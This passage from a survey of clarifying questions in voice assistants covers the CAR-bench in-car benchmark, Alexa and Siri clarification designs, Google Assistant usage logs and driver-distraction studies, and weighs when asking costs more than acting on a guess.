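A burden of 6 could mean five interruptions a minute with four words repeated each time. In the recordings of family and friends in 12 languages, listeners signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes, so PARDON would interrupt about seven times as often. A language model that chose among the recogniser's five best guesses removed 6% of the errors in the meetings without interrupting anyone, and PARDON needed a burden of about 2 to do better. Filtering out the noise first raised the error rate from 30.0% to 32.4%.

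PARDON makes most sense where an accurate record is worth the disruption. For short commands, its training method is the useful part. An assistant trained to recognize which errors a repetition can fix would say "Could you repeat that?" for those errors and try something else for the rest.

### Looking for the answer before asking

In CAR-bench, the recogniser's errors disappear because the user and the assistant exchange only text. The assistant can use 58 tools to look up routes, read the calendar or operate the car, and it must obey 19 rules. In the disambiguation tasks, a request leaves something open. The assistant has to settle it by working through these sources in order:

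1. the fixed rules
2. what the user explicitly asked for
3. the user's stored preferences
4. default choices, such as the fastest route
5. the situation, such as which window is open
6. a question to the user

The in-car assistant is expected to try to resolve an ambiguity itself before asking the user. It fails if it acts too early and leaves the car in the wrong state, or if it asks for something it could have looked up. A wrong action counts as a failure even if the assistant corrects it later, because a window that opens unexpectedly can distract the driver.

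Kirmayr and colleagues illustrate this on their project page with a driver who asks for the sunroof to be opened, without specifying how far. The driver's stored preference is 50%. The rules require the sunshade to be open first, and they require the driver's agreement if the weather is bad. In the failed run, the assistant did the following:

1. It checked the sunroof and the sunshade, and both were closed.
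2. It checked the weather, which was rainy and −9°C.
3. It asked whether the driver still wanted the sunroof open, and the driver said yes.
4. It opened the sunshade fully.
5. It opened the sunroof fully, without having looked up the driver's preference.

The assistant asked a sensible question about the rain but then guessed the opening distance, the one detail it could have looked up. Asking "How far?" would also have failed the test. The assistant would have passed if it had looked up the preference and asked "Shall I open it halfway?", because the test allows it to confirm a choice it has already worked out. If the car had stored no preference and the assistant had no other way to determine the distance, "How far?" would have been the right question.

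CAR-bench's rule for asking is stricter than the cost calculation described earlier. If two options remain valid after every check, Kirmayr and colleagues forbid the assistant to rank them. It must ask, even when one is far more likely and a mistake would be easy to undo. This makes scoring clear, but it means CAR-bench measures whether an assistant follows a policy, which isn't quite the same as whether its questions are worth the driver's time. EVA-Bench, the voice-agent test that also scores brevity, is closer to the cost calculation because its guidelines treat clarification as most important before an operation that can't be undone. CAR-bench also has some rules of this kind, such as requiring confirmation before sending an email.

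CAR-bench also does not penalize an assistant for looking something up. Kirmayr and colleagues measured an average of 22.7 seconds per call to GPT-5, 5.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are old models now, and an assistant can run several lookups in one step. But if checking a preference requires an extra five-second call, asking "How far?" and hearing "Halfway" may be faster.

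### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Each model attempts every task three times. Kirmayr and colleagues report how many tasks it solved at least once, which suggests what it can do, and how many it solved all three times, which suggests whether a driver could rely on it. These are results for the disambiguation tasks, including one model that appears only on the project page:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times |
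|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 66% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 62% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 46% | 22% |

In June 2026, the project page illustrated the gap with figures of 70% and 46%, but these came from different models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68% to 46%.

Kirmayr and colleagues emphasise inconsistency, and the table shows that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. But it failed another 32% on all three attempts. If it had had the same 58% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 93% of the tasks at least once and about 20% every time, whereas the actual figures were 68% and 46%. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it got wrong every time, and trying again wouldn't fix those.

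Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of the GPT-5 disambiguation failures they analysed to premature action. They describe the model as often either guessing or asking the user before it had gathered the information available to it. Training it simply to ask more questions would therefore fix some of these failures and cause others.

Small differences between models mean little here because the paper describes 50 disambiguation tasks, so the four-point gap between the top two models amounts to about two tasks. The paper has 240 tasks in total, while the project page lists 254, of which 56 are disambiguation tasks. The later CAR-bench challenge divides the 254 into 129 for training and 125 for validation, and keeps a further set hidden.

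### Results since June 2026

The 46% is no longer a good guide to what the best systems can do. In July, teams competed on 30 hidden tasks, ten of each type, in a challenge linked to the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference. One track restricted entrants to gpt-oss, a fast open model that had been near the bottom of the original table. The winning system in that track, described in *Policy as Code* (2026), surrounds the model with program code that enforces the rules. It solved 60% of the tasks on all three attempts, compared with 50% for the runner-up and 13.3% for the organisers' basic version. The winner was more consistent, but the runner-up solved more tasks at least once (76.7%, compared with 66.7%).

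The other track allowed any model. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an entry built on Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 80% of the tasks at least once and 53.3% every time. It beat the basic version by 13.3 points on the first measure but only 3.3 on the second. The entry's code removed mistakes from the model's drafts, but the model still wrote a different draft on each attempt.

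These scores combine all three types of task, so they can't be compared with the 46%. They do suggest that it is still hard to tell whether a request is unclear enough to need a question. A program can verify that the assistant checked the weather before opening the sunroof, or that the user said yes before it sent an email, but it can't easily make that judgment. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* also makes the point that code can confirm that the assistant asked, but not that it should have.

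Newer models are still inconsistent on other long tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 solved 48% in all 20 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 47%. These results give little reason to assume that a stronger model will handle the same unclear request the same way every day, although the test wasn't about clarification and 20 successes in a row are much harder to achieve than three.

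### What a simulated user leaves out

The instructions for the simulated driver in CAR-bench tell it to withhold details until the assistant asks for them, which creates a need for questions. They also tell it not to object if the assistant does something wrong without being asked. A real driver whose sunroof opened too far would say "Halfway!", and for a command that is easy to reverse, that may be quicker than any question. CAR-bench can't show whether acting first and accepting a correction would work better, because it counts the first wrong action as a failure and the simulated driver never objects.

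The simulated driver also makes mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 disambiguation tasks, inspected the failed conversations, and found user errors in seven. In four tasks, these errors were the only reason the model didn't succeed on all five attempts, so a perfect assistant would have scored about 92%. Varying the driver's age, manner and technical knowledge had no significant effect on performance, but because one language model played all the drivers, this is only weak evidence that assistants serve everyone equally well.

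Peng and colleagues tried to make their simulated user less ideal. One version described what it wanted imprecisely, and another also had little patience and could refuse to answer follow-up questions. The quality of the system's final answers barely changed. But the replies reached the system as text, and the impatience came from an instruction. The simulated user doesn't get more annoyed with the third question than with the first, forget the start of a 50-word question before the end, or have to watch the road while it answers.

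These tests also treat mishearing and ambiguity separately, although a real assistant can meet both in one command. Suppose the driver asks to open the sunroof fifteen percent and the recogniser writes "fifty". In CAR-bench, an explicit request outranks a stored preference, so the assistant has no reason to check the preference. If it does check, it finds a preference of 50%, which seems to confirm the misheard number.

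## Records of commercial assistants in use

A company that runs a voice assistant has records of real users getting annoyed and repeating commands louder, which a simulated driver never does. Kim, Wang and colleagues used such records in *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* to train a model that decides which uncertain commands warrant a clarifying question. They worked in Amazon's Alexa AI group and describe their data only as coming from a large commercial assistant, presumably Alexa.

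They wanted to replace confidence thresholds, which are hard to set in a system with many components. A designer might treat a command as uncertain if the recogniser's second-best transcript scores above 30%, but require 80% from the component that works out which action the user wants. Different teams also update these components at different times, so a threshold that worked in spring may be wrong by autumn. Kim and colleagues kept the thresholds as a first filter and trained a second model to look at everything the filter caught. They defined five kinds of doubt:

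| Kind of doubt | How the system detects it | Example | Possible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar transcripts | Two transcripts differ slightly, score about the same and give different details | "Thirteen minutes" or "thirty minutes" | "Do you mean thirteen or thirty?" |
| Unclear action | Two actions score about the same | "Turn on off" | "Do you mean turn on or turn off?" |
| Competing readings | Two complete readings score about the same | "Get me a ride" | "Do you want Uber or Lyft?" |
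| Noise | The background is very loud, whatever the recogniser's confidence | "Turn on the lig..." | "Sorry, could you repeat it?" |
| Cut-off speech | The command ends in a word such as "the", "my" or "by" | "Turn on the" | "Sorry, turn on what?" |

For each command, the assistant ranks the possible readings. "Harry Potter" could be a request for the film, the book, the soundtrack or an encyclopedia entry, or the user might have said "Larry Potter". The model receives the top reading and the best alternative for each kind of doubt that applies. For each reading, it gets the transcript, the recogniser's confidence, the action and its score, the subject area and details such as the title. It also gets the noise level and whether the user has just repeated a command, which often means the first attempt failed. It compares the readings and decides whether to ask for clarification.

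Tens of millions of commands were too many to label by hand, so Kim and colleagues used a separate model that estimates user satisfaction from the command, the assistant's response and what the user said next. They labelled a command as needing a clarifying question if it was ambiguous and the user seemed dissatisfied. The test set contained 30.4 million ambiguous commands, all recorded later than the training data. About 23% of them needed a question by this definition.

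### What always asking would cost

Kim and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of the system's questions that were needed, and recall (*R*) is the share of needed questions that it asked.

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A system that asks about every ambiguous command has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 23%, so its F1 is about 37%. The best model raised F1 by 81%, to about 67%. Kim and colleagues published only relative gains, for confidentiality, so the 67% is calculated from their figures. A simpler version that used only the top reading and the context raised F1 by 78%, so comparing the alternative readings added about one point of F1.

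The gains the paper reports for separate kinds of doubt can't all be right. Combined with the paper's own counts, the gains for competing readings and cut-off speech would put F1 above 100%.

The counts themselves are more useful. Under the basic rule for when a question is worth asking, always asking about ambiguous commands pays only if a wrong action costs more than 1/0.23, or about 4.3, times as much as a question. This assumes that the assistant always understands the answer. If one answer in ten still left it with the wrong reading, the figure would be 7.7. The break-even point also varies with the kind of doubt:

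| Kind of doubt | Ambiguous commands in the test | Share labelled as needing a question | Always asking pays if a wrong action costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar transcripts | 4.6 million | 17% | 5.9 questions |
| Unclear action | 4.5 million | 11% | 9.2 questions |
| Competing readings | 0.34 million | 27% | 3.7 questions |
| Noise | 18.2 million | 21% | 4.8 questions |
| Cut-off speech | 2.8 million | 61% | 1.6 questions |

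An assistant that hears "Turn on the" should nearly always ask "Turn on what?", since it has little to act on. The case for asking the cook whether she said "thirteen" or "thirty" is weaker than it looks, because in five out of six commands like hers, the user was apparently content with the assistant's first guess. If a question takes 4 seconds, asking every time saves time only when a wrong timer wastes more than about 24 seconds, which it can easily do.

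F1 ignores these costs. It treats a wrong song and a wrong alarm as equally bad, so a model with a higher F1 isn't always the better choice. Suppose the best model's precision and recall are both 67%, which would give the right F1. The next table compares three policies for 100 ambiguous commands, with costs measured in questions:

| Policy | Questions asked | Wrong actions | Total cost if a wrong action costs 3 questions | Total cost if a wrong action costs 15 questions |
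|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 23 | 69 | 345 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Use the model | 23 | 7.6 | 46 | 137 |

On these assumptions, the model is the best policy when a wrong action is about 1.5 to 10 times as bad as a question. Above that, the harm from the mistakes it lets through outweighs the benefit of asking fewer questions. Amazon could lower the score that triggers a question, but it would need to do so separately for serious commands.

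### Whether a dissatisfied user needed a question

All of these figures depend on the labels, and dissatisfaction doesn't prove that a question would have helped. A user may be annoyed because the song isn't in the catalogue or the light bulb has lost its connection. The right interpretation may be missing from the assistant's list, so "Do you mean A or B?" offers two wrong answers. In a noisy room, the assistant may also mishear the user's answer, which matters a lot because noise accounts for 60% of the test set. The 23% figure may therefore be too high.

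It may also be too low. A user who hears "OK" may not learn that the timer is wrong until the pasta is ruined, and what she says next to the assistant may not show it. Someone who gives up and uses the oven clock leaves no complaint in the record. A user can also be happy with a lucky guess when the command was serious enough that the assistant should have checked.

Kim and colleagues recognise that the labels are indirect and describe a better method. Once an assistant has started asking questions, its records include the interpretation each user chose. A question was unnecessary if the user chose the interpretation the assistant would have acted on anyway, and it prevented a mistake if the user chose another. This would measure the value of a question directly, at least for the commands the assistant asked about. To learn about the others, Amazon would have to ask about some of them at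 random, as Bohus and Rudnicky did with their recovery strategies.

The test also measured only how well the model's decisions matched the labels. Nobody heard the model's questions, so the 81% gain does not measure satisfaction.

### From Alexa's first questions to Alexa+

Amazon announced in 2020 that Alexa would start asking users to clarify some requests. According to Tech Brew's *Amazon Alexa Introduces Clarification Questions*, it planned to begin with smart-home commands and eventually cover everything. Salim Roukos, who led language research at IBM, thought starting with simple uses was the key. The assistant has to determine whether more information would let it fulfil the request, which part to ask about and how to word the question. "Play my favorite music" is a hard case because the system may be unable to classify it.

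Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models, began to reach users in March 2025. Amazon's help page *Conversations with Alexa+* says that Alexa asks clarifying questions when it doesn't understand a request. In the page's example, a user asks for help planning a summer trip, and Alexa asks how many days it will last. Here Alexa has understood the request but needs a detail the user didn't give. Such a question is much easier to get right than one about a misheard word, because the assistant can identify exactly what is missing.

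Amazon also promises that users need to correct a wrong song only once. If someone asks for "Hello" and gets Lionel Richie's song when she meant Adele's, Alexa will remember her correction. This internal resolution makes sense for songs, because a wrong song wastes a few seconds and one correction can replace a question every time she asks for it. But a living-room speaker serves several people, and unless Alexa can tell their voices apart, one person's correction may make it play the wrong song for someone else.

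For the smart home, Amazon now emphasizes avoiding questions more than asking them. In Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, Alexa responds to "It's dark in this room" by adjusting the lights in the appropriate room, and it can identify a recently connected lamp from the phrase "the new light in the living room." Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) describes a more complex choice. A parent says that a football shirt needs a deep clean but that the label allows only cold water, and Alexa picks one of 30 washing-machine cycles, with an extra rinse and a slow spin. A voice menu with 30 options would be tedious, but if Alexa picks the wrong cycle, the parent may not find out until the shirt has shrunk, so it would help if Alexa said its choice aloud before the wash starts.

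These pages describe what Amazon intends. Daniel Wroclawski's experience using Alexa+, described in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, was mixed. The command "Turn on the light over the sink" worked, and when he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ switched on the extractor fan. The old Alexa had regularly failed to understand his five-year-old son because of the boy's "ums", pauses and repeated words, but Alexa+ understood almost every request.

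When Wroclawski used Alexa+ to order an Uber, it got both the pick-up address and the destination wrong, although it gave the correct home address when he asked for it. He doesn't say whether Alexa+ read the addresses back before ordering. A lookup should have settled the pick-up address without a question, and an explicit confirmation could have caught both errors. This report covers one reviewer's household during an early-access period, so it doesn't show how often Alexa+ makes such mistakes.

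### When Siri asks and when it goes ahead

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, in June 2026, with access to personal context and awareness of what is on the screen. Apple extended it to more languages on 26 October. In a session for developers, Apple (2026) describes three points at which a question can arise:

1. Siri may ask the user to choose before it involves an app at all, for example between contacts with similar names.
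2. Once it has all the details, Siri may ask the user to confirm an action that has side effects.
3. While the app carries out the command, the app itself can ask for something it still needs.

Whether Siri asks for confirmation depends mainly on what a mistake would do. Siri may change a private calendar event without checking but ask before changing "Crew Lunch", an event with other attendees. It treats everything in an app as private unless the developer marks it as shared or public, so a developer who forgets to do this may unknowingly remove a useful confirmation. Apple engineer Antonio Cancio says the reason for confirming is the risk of unintended side effects, which he calls a known risk with large language models. Confirmation therefore protects against the model's mistakes as well as misheard words.

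Apple's *IntentParameter* lists separate calls for the three kinds of question that developers can add. An app can request a missing value, ask the user to confirm a value, or ask them to choose among several. These correspond closely to the targeted question, the explicit confirmation and the list of options. None corresponds to an open request, presumably because the app receives values that Siri has already extracted rather than the user's speech.

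Cancio demonstrates the first kind with a timer. His sample app normally doesn't require a timer to have a name, but if another one is already running, it asks the user to name the new one. The command was already clear, but the question prevents ambiguity later if the user says "Stop the timer" while two are running.

In an Apple forum thread, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a developer wanted Siri to say that a command would delete 42 database entries and ask whether to proceed. An Apple engineer replied that Siri may confirm deletions automatically, and that the app can also request confirmation itself. Siri's automatic confirmation may not include the number of entries, which only the app knows. Hearing that number would alert a user who expected to delete only three.

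Apple tells developers to ask clarifying questions "sparingly to avoid friction", and much of the session is about making them unnecessary. An app can report what people do in it, so that Siri learns which messaging service someone uses for a particular friend. It can also report which items are on the screen, so that "Play the third one" has a definite meaning. If the app takes too long to identify those items, Siri may play something else or ask a question, even if the request was clear. Cancio warns that people can abandon the request when either happens.

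In Apple's older *needsValue()* interface, if an app reports that a value is missing, Siri prompts the user and passes the answer back, repeating this until the app accepts a value. Paek and Horvitz's sliders, which increased the penalty for each successive repair, would have stopped the cycle sooner.

In *SwiftUI App Intent throws error when using requestDisambiguation with @Parameter property wrapper*, a developer building a travel app complained that Siri asked the user to choose a trip but would not accept a spoken answer. Someone wearing earphones with the phone in a bag would be unable to respond. This is a single complaint, and the fault may have been in the developer's code.

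### Gemini, from shopping lists to front doors

Google began replacing Google Assistant on its home speakers with Gemini in October 2025. Google's *Gemini for Home* describes a user who asks Gemini to add the ingredients for pad thai to the shopping list, and Gemini first asks about dietary restrictions or portion sizes. Gemini infers other details without asking. If someone upstairs says that they are about to cook and want the lights on by the stove, Gemini turns on the kitchen lights downstairs. It can also set a timer for an egg without being told how long. Guessing the time is riskier than Google implies, because soft-boiled and hard-boiled eggs need different times and only the user knows which she wants.

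Google treats actions that affect security differently. Its developer page, Google's *Secondary User Verification*, still refers to Google Assistant, and it sets out when a device maker can or must add a check:

| Command | Required check |
|---|---|
| Turn on a light | None |
| Lock a door | None (the device maker can add a yes-or-no question) |
| Unlock a door | PIN |
| Open a door, garage, gate or window | PIN |
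| Turn a security camera on or off | PIN |
| Disarm an alarm | PIN |
| Restart a router | PIN |

The assistant first sends the command to the device maker's service, which rejects it and requests confirmation. The assistant then asks the user. If she agrees, it resends the command with her answer attached, and the service carries it out. If a PIN is required, the service also checks the number, and after too many wrong attempts it can direct the user to the app.

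The difference between locking and unlocking comes from the harm a mistake could do. If the assistant wrongly locks the door, someone may have to find a key, but if it wrongly unlocks it, a burglar can walk in. A PIN differs from a clarification request because it checks whether the speaker is entitled to give the command, which the assistant may need to know even when it has understood "Unlock the door" perfectly. A high confidence score can't establish this, but context sometimes can. Google suggests that a device maker could skip the check if the user's electronic key fob is near the door.

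Google's examples of yes-or-no checks vary in quality. When a user asks to dim a lamp, the assistant replies "Dimming the living room light. Are you sure?" This wastes the user's time, since she can see the lamp and change it back. When a user asks to switch the air conditioner to heat, the assistant asks whether to set the heat to 28 degrees. She never mentioned a temperature, so she learns from the question about a setting she might not want.

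*The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) introduced tools that let assistants such as Gemini operate apps on Android phones. One of them, AppFunctions, lets an app offer the assistant functions such as "create a task". Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* shows how developers mark each detail as required or optional. A task, for instance, needs a title but not a due date or a place. If a required detail is missing, the app returns an error that explains the problem, and the assistant has to ask the user, find the detail elsewhere or give up. Developers on Apple's platforms can write the question themselves, but with AppFunctions the assistant chooses the wording. That should make it easier to ask for two missing details at once, though the app has more information about which answers it can accept.

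In May 2026, only trusted testers could use AppFunctions with Gemini. According to InfoQ (2026), Google requires users to confirm sensitive actions such as purchases, and lets them watch the assistant's progress and take over.

Gemini Live, Gemini's most conversational mode, listens for up to about 15 seconds after each reply and lets users interrupt it, according to Google's help pages. But it can't control devices during a conversation, so it is poorly suited to device commands that need clarification. To turn on a light, the user has to say "Hey Google" again, which ends the conversation.

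Apple and Google both decide whether to ask for confirmation largely by what the action could do, which is the *E* in the basic rule. Their documentation is much vaguer about doubt. It often uses "may" and gives no figures for how often the assistants ask or how often the answer changes what they do.

### What people ask for and what they do when it fails

The best public record of everyday use comes from Google Assistant before Gemini replaced it. Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, paid 173 people to download and share their own histories. These covered about three years and contained 627,978 events, including 392,919 spoken commands and questions as well as alarms and notifications.

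Most spoken requests were simple. Controlling lights and other devices made up 26.5% of them, playing music or other audio 19.6%, and adjusting or stopping audio 17%. "Turn on the" occurred 22,373 times and "turn off the" 22,089 times. Mistakes with such commands are usually obvious and easy to undo, so *E* is small and the assistant should mostly act on its best guess. Mistakes with timers matter more, but "a timer for" occurred only 8,178 times.

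Trippas and colleagues divided the histories into sessions, starting a new one after 15 minutes without activity. Of the 292,098 sessions, 55% contained a single event and only 14% contained four or more. An answered clarification request should normally take at least two events, so most sessions can't have included one. The histories don't show whether the command in a single-event session worked or the user gave up.

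Google Assistant logged 45,002 events, or 7% of the total, as "unknown voice command". Trippas and colleagues suggest that these reflect weaknesses in recognition or users' trouble making themselves understood. Some may have come from a television, since stray sound caused most of the failures in Schneider and colleagues' smartwatch study. Another 69,919 events were activations that timed out, and again the log doesn't show whether each was a false alarm or a person who hesitated too long.

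Searches give a better view of who repairs failed exchanges. Trippas and colleagues identified 50,190 genuine search questions, and the assistant apologised or fell back on a list of results for about 3,000 (6%) of them. They also read 70 longer search sessions and found that users reworded their questions in 39. Rewording doesn't always follow a failure, since people also asked slightly different questions as they learned more. Even so, the rewording suggests that users often had to work out what had gone wrong and try again, which a targeted question from the assistant could have spared them.

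The study didn't count clarification requests, and its filtering may have removed the short replies people give to them, such as "yes" and "continue". The recordings of older adults at home are better suited to studying how people react to errors, because they include the ten seconds after each exchange and can capture reactions, such as a sigh, that a log of commands would miss.

About 85% of participants said they were satisfied with Google Assistant, despite all the unknown commands. They may have learned to ask only for things that worked, in which case a more ambitious user would need a clarifying question more often than their histories suggest. Only 17% lived alone, so many of the histories probably mix several people's habits. Trippas and colleagues could not reliably tell household members apart, and a shared speaker has the same problem when it uses past requests to decide whose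 "Hello" to play.

### Who would face the most questions

Some people would hear far more questions than others. Trippas and colleagues can't show how much the burden varies with accent, because 95% of their participants were native speakers of English and nearly all lived in the United States or Britain. But the basic rule shows what would happen if a recogniser understood one person much better than another. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a question takes 4 seconds and a wrong action wastes 60:

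| | Speaker the assistant recognises well | Speaker the assistant recognises badly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong reading without a question | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of a wrong reading after a question | 2% | 10% |
| Expected loss if the assistant acts | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Expected loss if the assistant asks | 5.2 seconds | 10 seconds |

The assistant should act at once for the first speaker and ask the second a clarifying question after every command. Even then, she loses more than three times as much time as he does. Asking saves her only 2 seconds because the assistant also has trouble with her answers.

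The room-booking trial suggests that this second disadvantage is real, because the system recovered from failures much less often with non-native speakers of English. That system is two decades old and current recognisers are far better, so the gap may be very different now.

An assistant might also ask too few questions of a speaker it recognises badly. The ordinary confidence score that Peng and colleagues tested missed most of the wrong words in accented English. An assistant that relied on it would often act on the wrong command without asking, for example by setting the wrong timer. In the company's records, the speaker might then look like someone who rarely needs clarification.

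Asking each group of speakers the same number of questions would therefore be a bad target. A company could instead compare groups by how often the assistant does what they wanted and how long it takes, including the time spent on questions. For people whose speech the recogniser handles badly, the assistant could also rely more on yes-or-no questions and on-screen choices.

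## Driving studies and assistants in cars

On-screen choices help when a recogniser handles someone's speech badly, but they are of little use to a driver. Suppose a driver says "Call Peter" as she joins a motorway, and the assistant asks "Peter Novak or Peter Hall?" She has to listen, remember both names, choose one and answer while checking her mirrors. She can choose when to give the command but not when the assistant asks its question, and a lorry may have pulled out in between.

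The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile* lists three sources of driver distraction: eyes off the road, hands off the wheel and mind off the task. A purely spoken question leaves the driver's eyes and hands free, so any distraction is mostly mental. Mental distraction is the hardest kind to study, and many drivers discount it. According to the Foundation, 66% of licensed drivers considered using a hand-held phone at the wheel unacceptable, but 56% considered a hands-free phone acceptable.

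Psychologists disagree about how much a conversation should interfere with driving. According to one theory, people have separate mental resources for different kinds of work. Driving uses vision, spatial memory and the hands, while conversation uses hearing, verbal memory and the voice, so a driver should be able to do both at once. According to another, all decisions compete for the same limited capacity, so deciding how to answer "Peter Novak or Peter Hall?" would delay the decision to brake, even though the driver hears the question and sees the hazard.

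### Braking while talking to a computer

For *Speech-based Interaction with In-vehicle Computers* (2001), Lee, Caven and colleagues had 24 drivers aged 18 to 24 follow a car in a simulator at about 40 miles an hour. The car ahead braked unpredictably four times in each five-minute drive. In half of the drives, the participants also handled e-mail by voice through spoken menus. An experimenter secretly did the speech recognition, so the system never misheard anyone.

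Drivers took 1.01 seconds on average to start lifting their foot off the accelerator when they were only driving, and 1.32 seconds when the e-mail system was in use. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 5.5 metres in the extra 0.31 seconds. This delay occurred even though the system's speech recognition was perfect. The participants had learned to expect the braking, and Lee and colleagues think a surprise would have produced a longer delay.

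Half of the drivers used menus with two options at each step, and the others used menus with four to seven. Drivers rated the longer menus as more distracting (59 out of 100, compared with 38 for the short ones) and also rated the workload higher. The difference in reaction time (1.41 seconds versus 1.23) was well within what chance could produce. But each driver used only one version, so differences between people could easily have hidden a real effect. The experiment therefore can't show how many names an assistant can safely read out to a driver.

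### What recognition errors add

Assistants mostly ask for clarification when something has gone wrong, so how much errors distract drivers matters as much as how much talking does. Strayer, Turrill and colleagues (2014) measured both for the AAA Foundation in *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile II*. They ran the same tasks with 45 people in a laboratory, 41 in a simulator, and 40 in a real car on residential streets.

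In all three settings, a small light near the participant's eye came on every three to five seconds, and the participant had to press a button if it was green. People who are concentrating on something else respond later and miss more lights. The researchers combined these responses with questionnaires, driving measures and recordings of heart and brain activity into a single workload scale, on which 1 is driving with no other task and 5 is driving while checking sums and memorising words.

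| Task | Workload |
|---|---|
| Giving the car short commands | 1.88 |
| Listening to messages | 2.18 |
| Using a spoken menu that always understood | 2.83 |
| Listening to messages and dictating replies | 3.08 |
| Using a spoken menu that made errors | 3.67 |
| Using Siri as it was at the time | 4.15 |

The two spoken menus were identical except that one misunderstood the driver or went to the wrong place about once every 70 seconds. These errors increased the workload that the menu added to driving by almost half, from 1.83 points to 2.67. Siri scored worst, and in a later report the researchers blamed its unreliability. It could respond differently to seemingly identical commands, and a mistake in a dictated message meant starting again. Present-day assistants are far better at both, so the Siri figure is out of date, but the comparison of the two menus doesn't depend on any particular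 product.

Strayer and colleagues' results support asking a question when it prevents an error. The error-free menu was also a series of questions and answers, and drivers found it easier than the same exchange with errors. But the researchers didn't test a menu that asked drivers to confirm words it might have misrecognized, which would have had fewer errors but more turns.

A more pleasant voice doesn't seem to reduce the workload, since drivers found messages just as demanding in a recorded human voice as in a synthetic one. Listening accounted for about 55% of the extra workload of handling messages, and composing replies for 45%. A question that needs only "yes" should therefore take less effort than one that needs a sentence, although these experiments didn't compare the two.

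In the team's next report, *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015), 257 people aged 21 to 70 made calls and tuned the radio by voice in one of ten new cars. The average workload was 3.34, ranging from 2.37 in the Chevrolet Equinox to 4.57 in the Mazda 6. The Chevrolet Malibu had the same MyLink voice system as the Equinox but scored 3.39. Drivers had more trouble getting the Malibu to recognize their speech, and Strayer and colleagues suspect that cabin noise and the position of the microphone were part of the cause. If they are right, better speech recognition lowered the workload in the Equinox by about one point on the scale. However, different people drove the two cars, and the cars differed in other ways.

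Practice helped only a little. Drivers had the car for five days and used voice commands about 22 times on average, but afterwards they still responded to the light 42% more slowly during a voice task than when only driving. Older drivers responded 18% more slowly than young drivers when only driving, and 30% more slowly during a voice task.

### The half-minute after a voice task

The 2015 experiment also showed that distraction continues after the talking stops. Strayer and colleagues sorted drivers' responses by how long ago the last voice task had ended, in steps of three seconds. The extra workload faded gradually:

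| Time since the voice task ended | Workload, judged by reaction time |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | 4 |
| About 9 seconds | 3 |
| About 15 seconds | 2 |
| 27 seconds | Slightly but measurably above driving alone |

Each doubling of the time since the voice task ended cut reaction times by about 12%. At the 25-mile-an-hour limit on the test route, a car travels about 300 metres in 27 seconds. The researchers suggest that drivers need time to return their full attention to the road after a voice task. Some drivers may also have been waiting for the next instruction, since the experiment gave them a new task about every 90 seconds. That would make the effect seem to last longer than it does in ordinary driving.

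This lingering distraction affects when an assistant should ask a clarification question. Suppose that a question and answer take 4 seconds and slow the driver's reactions for another 27 seconds, as a complete voice task does. If the assistant asks as soon as she finishes her command, her reactions return to normal about 31 seconds later. If it waits half a minute, she recovers from the command and is then distracted again by the question, so her reactions are slower than normal for 58 seconds in total. The 27-second assumption probably overstates the lasting effect of a short question, which nobody has measured. Still, postponing a question requires a better reason than politeness, such as a junction ahead.

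### Several short questions or one long command

Carmakers have built two kinds of voice system, which in effect ask the driver many questions or almost none. With a layered menu, the driver says she wants to make a call, then whom to call, then picks the home, work or mobile number. With a "one-shot" design, she says "Call Peter Novak at work" and the system places the call.

Mehler, Kidd and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-modal assessment of on-road demand of voice and manual phone calling*, compared the two on real roads. They came from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Forty people drove a Volvo XC60 with a layered menu, and another 40 drove a Chevrolet Equinox with a one-shot system. Both cars were 2013 models. The times are averages in seconds:

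| Task | Time to finish | Total time looking away from the road | Average length of a glance away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call by voice, layered menu (Volvo) | 38.2 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| Call by voice, one-shot (Chevrolet) | 21.6 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| Call by hand (Volvo) | 32.9 | 16.4 | 0.94 |
| Call by hand (Chevrolet) | 26.2 | 13.6 | 0.92 |
| Address by voice, layered menu (Volvo) | 80.6 | 22.6 | 0.82 |
| Address by voice, one-shot (Chevrolet) | 66.7 | 14.3 | 0.74 |

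The one-shot design, which asks fewer questions, was faster and kept drivers' eyes on the road for longer, but it led to many more errors. When drivers entered an address, the Chevrolet's recogniser made errors 31.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the Volvo's. Including drivers' own mistakes, such as wrong wording, raised the rates to 51% and 10.1%.

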